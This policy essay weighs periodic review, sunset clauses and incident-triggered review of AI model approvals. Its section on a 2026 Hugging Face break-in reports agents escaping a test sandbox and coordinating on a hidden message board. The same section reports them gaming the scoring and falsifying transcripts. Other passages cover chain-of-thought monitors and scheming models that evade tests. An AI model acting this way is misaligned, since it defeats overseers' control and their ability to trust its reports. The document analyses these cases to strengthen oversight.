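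A company can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's abilities, behaviour and means of acting have not changed. The second exception avoids unnecessary paperwork, but the risk can change even when the model has not. For example, attackers may find a reliable way past the safeguards. The company would then have to act under the general duty to update. That duty depends on somebody noticing the problem, whereas a compulsory check every six months would require somebody to look for it.

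### Rewriting the standard

All of these schedules are open to the objection that a company which writes its own standard can pass any review by changing the standard first.

Anthropic's record partly supports the objection. In May 2025 it narrowed its main security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, and it put its new safeguards into effect the same month. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. It clarified the new threshold in April and revised it in July, a week before the coverage date of the second Risk Report. Its roadmap had set a target of 15 May 2026 for the first phase of an ambitious security research programme. Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the target to 30 September so that the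 staff could do work it considered more useful.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new version's basic principle. After reading the August report, he concluded that he should take such policies seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it has not technically crossed one.

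Anthropic responds that it wrote its early standards when it knew much less. Language models in September 2023 were essentially chat programs, and nobody could have specified the right tests for systems that now write software and act without supervision. A company that could never revise its standards would have to keep using bad tests or write standards so vague that they never constrained it. Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument, writing that if companies could never loosen a rule, they could never risk making a strict one.

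The air-quality programme also supports this answer, since its greatest success was a rewritten standard. EPA would have protected people poorly if it had kept measuring black smoke after researchers found that smaller particles did more harm. Anthropic's revisions did not make its threshold impossible to meet. In July the company made the threshold harder to meet by specifying that AI would not meet it merely by keeping up a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. Four months later, it declared that it had met the threshold.

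The two cases differ in who controlled the change. EPA could change its standard only after a long public review in which outside scientists checked the evidence, and people who disagreed could sue. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. That is more than it has to disclose, but a looser standard can still apply to a review already under way.

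Mowshowitz wants companies to meet a much higher bar for changing a rule when an event that would test the rule is approaching. One way to do this is to delay any loosening of the rule. Suppose the company with the coding model promised in January to cut the model's network access if it breaks out more than once in twenty tests. In June the model breaks out twice, and the company now believes the test was unrealistic. It could publish its reasons and adopt a better test, but the July review would still apply the January limit. If the new test really is better, the model goes without network access for one review period. Without the delay, the company would risk nothing by claiming the test was flawed.

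A company should delay only changes that loosen a standard. When new evidence shows that a standard is too weak, the company should tighten it at once. SB 53 requires the same justification for a stricter framework as for a looser one, and in both cases the developer may publish that justification up to 30 days after making the change.

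## Approvals and laws that expire unless renewed

If an agency or a company misses a review date, whatever it approved usually stays in force. A sunset provision instead ends a law, programme or approval on a set date unless someone renews it. An early example is in the US Constitution, which lets Congress fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make legislators keep deciding, in public, whether the country needed an army.

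### Who has to win the vote

Congress can repeal a permanent law and renew a temporary one, so the two differ formally only in what happens if it does nothing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this difference matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each favour keeping a law with probability $q$, independently of one another. Opponents of a permanent law need all three to agree to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary law need all three to agree to renew it. Ignoring veto overrides, the chances that the law survives are

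$$P_{\text{permanent}}=1-(1-q)^3,\qquad P_{\text{temporary}}=q^3.$$

At $q=0.5$, the permanent law has an 87.5% chance of surviving and the temporary one 12.5%. Even at $q=0.8$, the temporary law survives only about half the time. Real votes are less independent, since one party may control all three, but an expiry date still shifts the burden to those who want to keep the law. If an AI approval expires, the company must win a ruling to keep selling its model, whereas without an expiry date the regulator must win one to stop it.

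Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more when a law comes up for renewal than when they passed it. This helps most when the first decision was likely to be wrong, so he recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, where public alarm may push legislators to overreact. Lobbyists who expect to return for the renewal also have more reason to tell the truth. But people may behave differently because a law is temporary. Firms rush to claim a tax break before it ends, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be, and they put off costly changes if they expect the requirement to lapse. If an AI law demanded expensive safeguards but expired in two years, firms could delay adopting them in the hope that it would not be renewed.

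Expiry also gives bargaining power to anyone who must consent to the renewal. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) cites a Texas senator's remark that legislators have little chance of getting answers from an agency unless its survival depends on their votes. A regulator could use the same leverage to get incident records from an AI company.

Repeated decisions take time, but Gersen doubts that temporary laws take more work overall than permanent ones. They are usually easier to pass, and nobody spends much effort repealing a law that will soon end. When the original decision was right, however, a renewal adds work and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good policy. If the term is as long as ten years, people treat the law as permanent for most of that time.

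### Sunset laws in the American states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 states had one by 1982. Under these laws, agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them after a review. Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group that had campaigned for the idea, surveyed all 35 states. According to its report, *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies, closed almost one in five and changed about one in three. In a third of the states, officials had seen agencies fix problems before a review.

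Stephens concluded that sunset laws were largely working, but the survey respondents were the officials who ran the reviews. Some of the closures also achieved little. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one of them was functioning. Half the states complained about the time reviews took, a median of 500 staff hours each. In Alabama, by contrast, the House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours in 1977.

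Enthusiasm for sunset laws then faded. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites a 1990 survey in which 12 states had stopped their reviews, for reasons including the cost, the lobbying and the small number of closures. Baugus and Bose list five states that had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida repealed its law in 2011. Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 more recent reviews in 11 states, which ended 21% of the boards and laws examined. Most of the boards and laws ended were in Ohio, which reviews many small, ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%.

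Agencies may improve to avoid closure, so a low closure rate doesn't prove that the threat of closure is useless. Baugus and Bose think such improvement is the main effect, and that legislatures carry out the threat just often enough to be believed. Texas, for example, once let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

Texas also reports large savings. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* gives a total of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on reviews. An earlier Nevada study, which Baugus and Bose cite, put Texas's savings at $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009, or $27 per dollar. The Nevada study relied on fiscal notes, in which the Texas legislature's budget staff forecast what a bill will cost or save. The newer total also includes $135 million that the state expects to save over the next five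 years. These figures are therefore largely predictions by the government that runs the reviews. If both totals are right, the reviews since 2009 have returned only about $9 per dollar, although the two counts start in different years. Baugus and Bose also cite a comparison of states that found no significant difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without.

### A 27% rise in GDP

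By far the largest claimed benefit of sunset laws comes from a 2025 study of about 60 years of state data by the economists Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares growth in states that adopted a sunset law with growth over the same years in states that had not, and attributes the gap to the law. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, after adjusting for measured differences. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that real GDP per head rose by an average of 27%, or about $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five years.

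The tapering is plausible, since the first reviews would remove the most obvious waste and agencies would then learn how to survive them. The size of the gain is much harder to believe. It implies extra growth each year of

$$1.27^{1/10}-1\approx 2.4\%,$$

which is more than the usual growth rate of American GDP per head. In 1982 the typical state was reviewing ten agencies a year, many of them small licensing boards, and it is hard to see how that could have more than doubled its growth. The states that adopted sunset laws may have prospered for other reasons. Texas, Louisiana and Alaska all did so in the late 1970s, for instance, when high oil prices were making them richer.

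The estimate also changes a lot with the method. When Jones and Quandt left out states that had no close match, the average gain became much smaller, and some groups of adopters appeared to lose. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the data record for the same study, gives the gain as 59.8%, or $14,000. Quandt and Jones also used synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted blend of others that resembled it before the law. Only Tennessee then showed a robust gain, of about $3,000 per person. Tennessee's law is unusually strict, because administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them (Cicero Institute, *New Research*). That is a reason to think that strict sunsets work better, but it is only one state. Quandt is also director of research at the Cicero Institute, whose *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*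 urges states to adopt such laws. An independent researcher should repeat the study before anyone relies on it.

### Expiry as a way to win votes

Supporters of a controversial law often offer a sunset clause to win over its opponents, who get a second chance to defeat it. In 2019, Underhill and Ayres tested whether this works on the public by asking 1,639 American adults to read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid. Each version of the law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and had no expiry date, a five-year limit, or a five-year limit that would apply unless the health department certified that the law had worked.

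Neither kind of limit raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, mainly among liberals, but did not raise conservatives' support for liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres named their paper after this difference, but the result is tentative because the sample had fewer conservatives than liberals, the comparisons within each group lacked statistical power, and members of the public may not react as legislators do.

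Underhill and Ayres also cite a study of 1,025 bills in the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13% of bills with time limits passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. In the study's model, the time limits accounted for part of this gap. But bills that have to pass, such as those that fund the government, often carry time limits for other reasons. Sponsors of an AI bill would therefore be taking a risk if they gave up permanence to try to gain votes.

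### Routine renewal, deadlock and lobbying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, with about half of its new powers due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate, which Gersen takes as evidence that renewal is not always automatic. Later renewals could still be automatic, as in 2010, when Congress extended three of the powers for a year without changing them.

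The national emergency that President George W. Bush declared after the September 11 attacks lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents of both parties did so for more than two decades. Renewal requires only the signature of the president, who also uses the emergency powers, so the expiry date puts almost no burden on anyone.

When many people must agree to renew a policy, the danger is that it lapses because they can't agree, whether or not it works. Several Patriot Act powers expired in June 2015 while the Senate was still debating what should replace them, and Congress restored most of them within days. Three powers lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal in time.

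Good evidence may also make no difference to whether a law is renewed. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers that Congress extended and then made permanent, despite extensive research showing that it had little or no effect on hiring. In 1994, Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effect on violent crime. The ban lapsed in 2004 amid lobbying by the National Rifle Association and election-year politics.

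Each renewal also gives organised interests another chance to influence the outcome. In Common Cause's survey, 70% of states reported that public hearings on sunset reviews drew 25 people or fewer on average. A third of the officials surveyed heard only from the professions the agencies regulated. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected the reviewers' advice. Frontier AI companies could likewise send lawyers and engineers to every renewal, while few of the people exposed to the risk would know it was happening.

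### Making expiry depend on a result

One way to give evidence more weight is to decide in advance which result will end a policy. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes this for major US regulations. An agency's inspector general would measure a regulation's actual costs and benefits at regular intervals. If the costs exceeded the benefits, the agency would have to rescind the regulation, change it or justify it again with updated figures. Manns suggests a pilot study first.

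This is milder than an ordinary sunset clause, because the regulation stays in force if the result is positive, unclear or missing. Even after a negative result, the agency can keep the regulation by justifying it better. That default is cautious for a safety rule, since people remain protected while the evidence is uncertain, but it would be lax for permission to sell an AI model.

Suppose a regulator will accept a coding model that breaks into other systems in fewer than 1% of test runs, and the company completes 100 runs without a break-in. The true rate could still be about 3%, by the $3/n$ rule for studies in which no event occurs. If only a bad result ends the approval, the model stays on sale because nobody has shown that it exceeds the limit. If the approval expires unless the company shows that the model is within the limit, the company loses it, and would have needed about 300 clean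 runs to keep it. The first rule therefore gives the company an incentive to test less, as does a weak comparison between model versions.

Underhill and Ayres distinguish two further designs. In the first, a successful evaluation renews the law automatically. In the second, it only allows the legislature to renew the law, so deadlock can still end a policy that has passed its evaluation.

Manns's choice of measure would also cause trouble in AI, because ten years without a disaster could mean either that a safety rule had prevented one or that there had never been much danger. A rule that worked could still fail its review, since the costs of complying would be easy to count and the disasters it prevented would not. The proposal also depends on inspectors general having more job security than they do. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

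### Japan's time-limited approvals

Since November 2014, Japan has granted temporary approvals for regenerative medicines, which use cells or genes to repair the body. A product can go on sale if early data suggest that it works and that its harms do not outweigh its benefits. The approval lasts up to seven years, according to guidance from Japan's drug agency, the PMDA. The company must collect more data during that time and apply for full approval.

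HeartSheet, one of the first products approved in this way, is a sheet of a patient's own muscle cells for treating severe heart failure. It went on sale after a trial of seven patients with no comparison group. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* reports that how well the heart pumped, the trial's main measure, got worse in two patients and did not change in the other five.

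*Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* reports that in September 2015 Terumo, the maker of HeartSheet, received five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* adds that Terumo got three more years in 2018, and that patients were paying part of the cost of a treatment still under study. Terumo applied for full approval in September 2023, just before the new deadline. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* records that an expert committee advised against approval in July 2024. The conditional approval was still in force then, and Pharma Japan's *HeartSheet's Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (2024) reported that the ministry would withdraw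 it in August at the earliest, almost nine years after HeartSheet went on sale.

A second product, the gene therapy Collategene for blocked leg arteries, also left the market without full approval. Its maker, AnGes, stopped selling it in June 2024 and planned a new application, according to Pharma Japan.

Japan conditionally approved Stemirac, a stem-cell treatment for spinal cord injury, in 2018 after 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade. There was no comparison group, and some people with such injuries partly recover anyway. On 15 October 2026 a government panel backed full approval. The health minister said Stemirac would be the first product to move from conditional to full approval under Japan's conditional approval scheme, according to *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026).

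Of the first four products, two have left the market, one is close to full approval, and the fourth, the brain tumour treatment Delytact, does not yet have it. Four cases are too few to judge the scheme, but the deadline did force Terumo to submit its data and the ministry to rule on them. The American approval of Exondys 51 had no expiry date to force a ruling, whereas Europe's conditional authorisations come up for renewal every year.

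Japan did not publish dedicated guidance on how companies should plan the later studies until March 2024, according to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*. In January 2026 it also began to make waiting less profitable by setting new pricing rules for conditionally approved regenerative medicines, after a government council had backed halving the profit element in their prices. The rules first affected Elevidys, the Duchenne gene therapy that had missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. An industry group warned that the change could discourage research. In March 2026 Japan gave conditional approval to two more therapies, made from reprogrammed stem cells, according to The Medicine Maker's *Japan Clears First iPSC Therapies for Clinical Use*.

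### What could expire in AI

If a law that restricts AI expires, developers are no longer bound by its restrictions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so opponents could end the testing by blocking a vote on renewal.

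President Trump applied the same default to energy regulations in April 2025. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that the order directed agencies to make existing rules expire after a year unless extended, for up to five years at a time. Each extension requires public comment on the rule's costs and benefits, so a short-staffed agency could lose a useful rule by not finishing the paperwork.

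When a law that restrains regulators expires, they regain their powers by default. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had become law, states would have regained their powers after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The EU's AI Act has no expiry date. The European Commission must review it periodically, but the Act stays in force whatever the reviews find. The Act puts a five-year limit on the Commission's power to amend some of its details, including the computing threshold that helps identify the most powerful models. That power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

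Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate expires unless the provider passes a new assessment, so the default is the cautious outcome. It lasts up to five years for AI in products such as medical devices and up to four years for other uses. Four years is a long time in AI, and most systems for hiring or credit decisions never get a certificate because their providers assess themselves. General-purpose models don't need one either. A shorter term would make companies submit new evidence more often, though customers who had come to depend on a model would press for its renewal.

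An exemption from the rules can expire too, which puts the company back under the ordinary requirements. Under the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, AI companies could apply for waivers from federal regulations for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The AI Act lets companies test certain high-risk systems in real conditions for six months before they meet all the usual requirements. They can extend the test by another six months if they notify the authorities and explain why, which is much easier than winning a new approval.

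Anyone who sets an expiry date for an AI model's approval must also decide whether the approval remains valid while a renewal application is pending. HeartSheet stayed on the market for at least ten months after its deadline while officials considered Terumo's application. The same delay would more than double the length of a six-month approval.

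## Reviews triggered by incidents, new capabilities or model changes

An approval that expires after six months can prove wrong in its second week, and only a review triggered by an event would reopen it in time. Useful triggers for an AI model are incidents in which it causes or nearly causes harm, new capabilities that the risk assessment assumed it lacked, and changes to the model or the tools around it.

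A trigger needs someone to notice the event, a duty to report it to whoever controls the approval, and a rule that the report must lead to a review. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of all events lead to a review ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$). Legislators have so far concentrated on the duty to report.

### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The bill's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers deaths and injuries that follow from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around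 controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, requires the emergency office to review each report from a developer, but does not require the office or the developer to reconsider whether the model should stay in use. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals once a year from January 2027, so a model's customers may never learn of an incident.

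New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for large developers to 72 hours. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor might find incidents that a company missed or failed to report, though possibly a year after they happened.

The EU's AI Act has a broader definition of "serious incident" for high-risk systems, which includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

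Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their most powerful models. The code also lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for updating a Model Report, the company's case that a model's risks are acceptable. Of these rules, this one comes closest to reopening an approval, because the company has to make that case again. None of the rules automatically reopens the deployment decision after an incident or suspends the model in the meantime.

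### Reports without a denominator

American drug companies also have 15 days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected, but doctors and patients report only if they choose to. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of side effects went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median rate, 30 reports of liver damage would mean about 500 cases, and across that range they would mean between about 170 and 1,500.

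Even the true number of cases would not show how dangerous the drug is, because a reporting system doesn't record how many people took it safely. The rate of harm is

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{reports}}{\text{share of cases reported}\times\text{number of users}},$$

and the reports supply only the top line. A drug with twice as many reports as its rival may simply have more users. Its reports may also rise because a newspaper covered the side effect, which makes doctors more likely to recognise and report it.

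AI developers could supply the missing denominator, since their logs record how many tasks a model has carried out, but SB 53 doesn't require them to report it. The state's reporting form must cover the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

*Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) explains that errors by medical AI are even easier to miss than drug side effects. A patient who gets a rash after taking a new drug can easily suspect the drug. But if software overlooks a tumour, the doctor sees a clean scan, and when the cancer appears a year later, nobody may connect it to the earlier scan. Software can also get worse gradually or perform poorly for one group of patients, and no single case would reveal either problem. During the first months of the pandemic, for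 example, systems that predict sepsis became much less accurate because hospitals were treating very different patients.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026. Its reporting database collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but not data on overall performance. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports for all medical devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions, and gain nothing by reporting more. Price cites a study of reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports. Most reports in the study described the error only as a "malfunction". The other devices probably had problems that were not reported.

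Almost a third of device reports also miss their deadline, and most of the late ones are more than six months overdue. Yet 43% of AI device recalls happen within a year of clearance, so a review triggered by such reports could start after the worst of the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far shows that a company can notice a problem several times without reviewing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers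 could already use.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give most of the chronology:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance |
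| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an internal software service had been compromised | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
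| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about separate activity led OpenAI to its agents' role | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The victim therefore detected the attack first. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a day after finding the connection. A deadline of 15 days or 72 hours from discovery would have made no difference, because the delay came in the eight weeks between when forbidden internet access was first seen and when OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

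On 27 June someone noticed the activity and told the on-call staff, so the first two parts of a trigger worked. But OpenAI had no rule that an agent's activity outside its test would stop the test until someone reviewed the activity. The on-call staff had to decide whether to stop the test, which would continue by default.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not cover this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

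OpenAI did not have to report the break-in under SB 53. A state emergency official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody was hurt and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is debatable, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the break-in better.

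The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that these did not trigger California's SB 53 either. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

### What OpenAI reassessed

By 25 July OpenAI had shut down the research model and stopped training its derivatives. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. On 28 July it promised to take its findings to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework.

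These steps mainly concern research. OpenAI's August post records no new decision on whether GPT-5.6 Sol should stay on sale, although agents running that model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI argues that customers get the model with safeguards the test lacked. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is good evidence for leaving the product on the market, but OpenAI gathered it after the incident and was the only party to assess it.

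OpenAI now also has the kind of rule it lacked in June. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What outsiders added

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents broke in to look for the test's answers. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked so they could fool it. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of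 the transcripts METR checked.

METR's finding matters because risk assessments rely on test scores and transcripts. A company can respond to stolen test answers by hiding the answers better, but test results are much harder to interpret when the models being tested are trying to manipulate the scoring and the records.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned its fixes. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing judgements. It has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, with access to the models, full transcripts, training data and staff, according to The Decoder.

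California could compel OpenAI to answer questions that METR had agreed not to pursue. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI had a complete list and chose to disclose at most about a third of the incidents, though that would still be a higher reporting rate than for most drug side effects.

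The state brought the case under consumer protection and public nuisance law, not SB 53. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and surrender profits. The attorney general claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court order could force the review that no reporting law required, but probably long after OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

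### Triggers for new capabilities

A company can also set a trigger that fires when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, before any harm occurs. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model until it had stronger security controls, because the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. A trigger worded that way is safer than one that requires proof, because it still applies when tests are weak or missing.

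An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case discusses in more detail how such triggers should work. In 2025, DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). It reasoned that a scheming model would need to be both very good at avoiding detection and sufficiently aware of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly on tests of both.

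*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that DeepMind had not explained how long the safety case's conclusion would hold. It recommends that developers state the period a safety case covers and set *re-evaluation triggers*, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. It also recommends that they define measurable *validity boundaries*, which specify the model version and setting of use the argument applies to, and the level of capability above which it no longer holds.

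For the January coding model, a validity boundary might limit the argument to this version, used inside customers' own networks, as long as it completes fewer than half the steps of an attack on a hardened network. If the model then scored 55% in March, the argument would no longer be valid, even if the model had never completed an attack. The company could start a review without first debating whether 55% was dangerous.

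Barrett and colleagues think such limits are particularly important because developers are working to improve the same abilities that a model must lack for the safety case to hold. Planning and understanding other people's beliefs make an assistant more useful but also help it deceive. DeepMind's early warning thresholds are meant to catch such gains in time, but they work only if the test can detect the ability.

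Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would reveal the ability with probability $s$ if it were there. If the test never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the chance that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{0.2(1-s)}{0.2(1-s)+0.8}.$$

If a model passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2%. If the test catches 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%, so passing is almost no evidence of safety. In tests for stealth, $s$ falls as the ability grows, because a model that is good enough at hiding can hide from the test. Barrett and colleagues write that such evaluations have a "finite shelf life", and that DeepMind gave no reason to think it hadn't already ended. Repeating the test more often doesn't help if the model evades it in the same way each time.

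The reviewers found moderate support for DeepMind's claim that the model did not show these abilities on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. A model that fails to edit its own settings in a test may not understand its situation, or it may understand but not act. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research.

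A developer should also review an approval when a test it relied on proves unreliable. Evaluators can check a test by running it on a model they have trained to hide a known skill. If the test misses the skill, they should stop relying on the test. When METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons, developers should have reviewed any approval that cited those tasks, whatever the latest score was.

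Reviews also take time. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. At the latest rate METR has measured, the time horizons of the companies' best models would nearly double over that period. Starting a review does not by itself protect anyone while the model stays in service.

### Changes approved in advance

Developers always know when they change a model, but they may not know about an incident or a hidden ability. The difficulty with model changes is deciding which ones matter enough to require a new approval. Developers will delay useful repairs if every update needs one, but if no update does, the original approval will soon cover a system that nobody assessed.

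The FDA traditionally requires manufacturers of AI medical devices to submit significant changes for clearance as new versions. Under its most common procedure, the manufacturer shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. But small differences can add up over a chain of such comparisons, as they can between versions of an AI model. In an extreme case that Price cites, the FDA cleared software for finding abnormalities in CT scans of the brain by comparing it with software for MRI scans of the breast.

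More recently, the FDA introduced the *predetermined change control plan*. In its first application, the manufacturer sets out which changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will test their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other change that would ordinarily need FDA review still needs it, and the manufacturer cannot use the plan to change what the device is for.

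Price gives the example of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. A plan could let the manufacturer add new smartphone cameras that meet set specifications, if it first checks the software's measurements with each camera. It could not let the manufacturer sell the software directly to patients, because the original evidence came from use by doctors, and patients might take worse photographs and lack the training to question a wrong answer.

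The FDA has not yet authorised any device that changes its own parameters automatically. Price notes that large language models are even harder to fit into the scheme because their answers can change with the documents and examples a user provides, even if the developer changes nothing.

### "Substantially modified" models

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both attach duties to major changes, but they differ in how they determine which changes count. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide, so each company chooses its own criteria. The developer only has to publish the report, and no official has to approve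 it.

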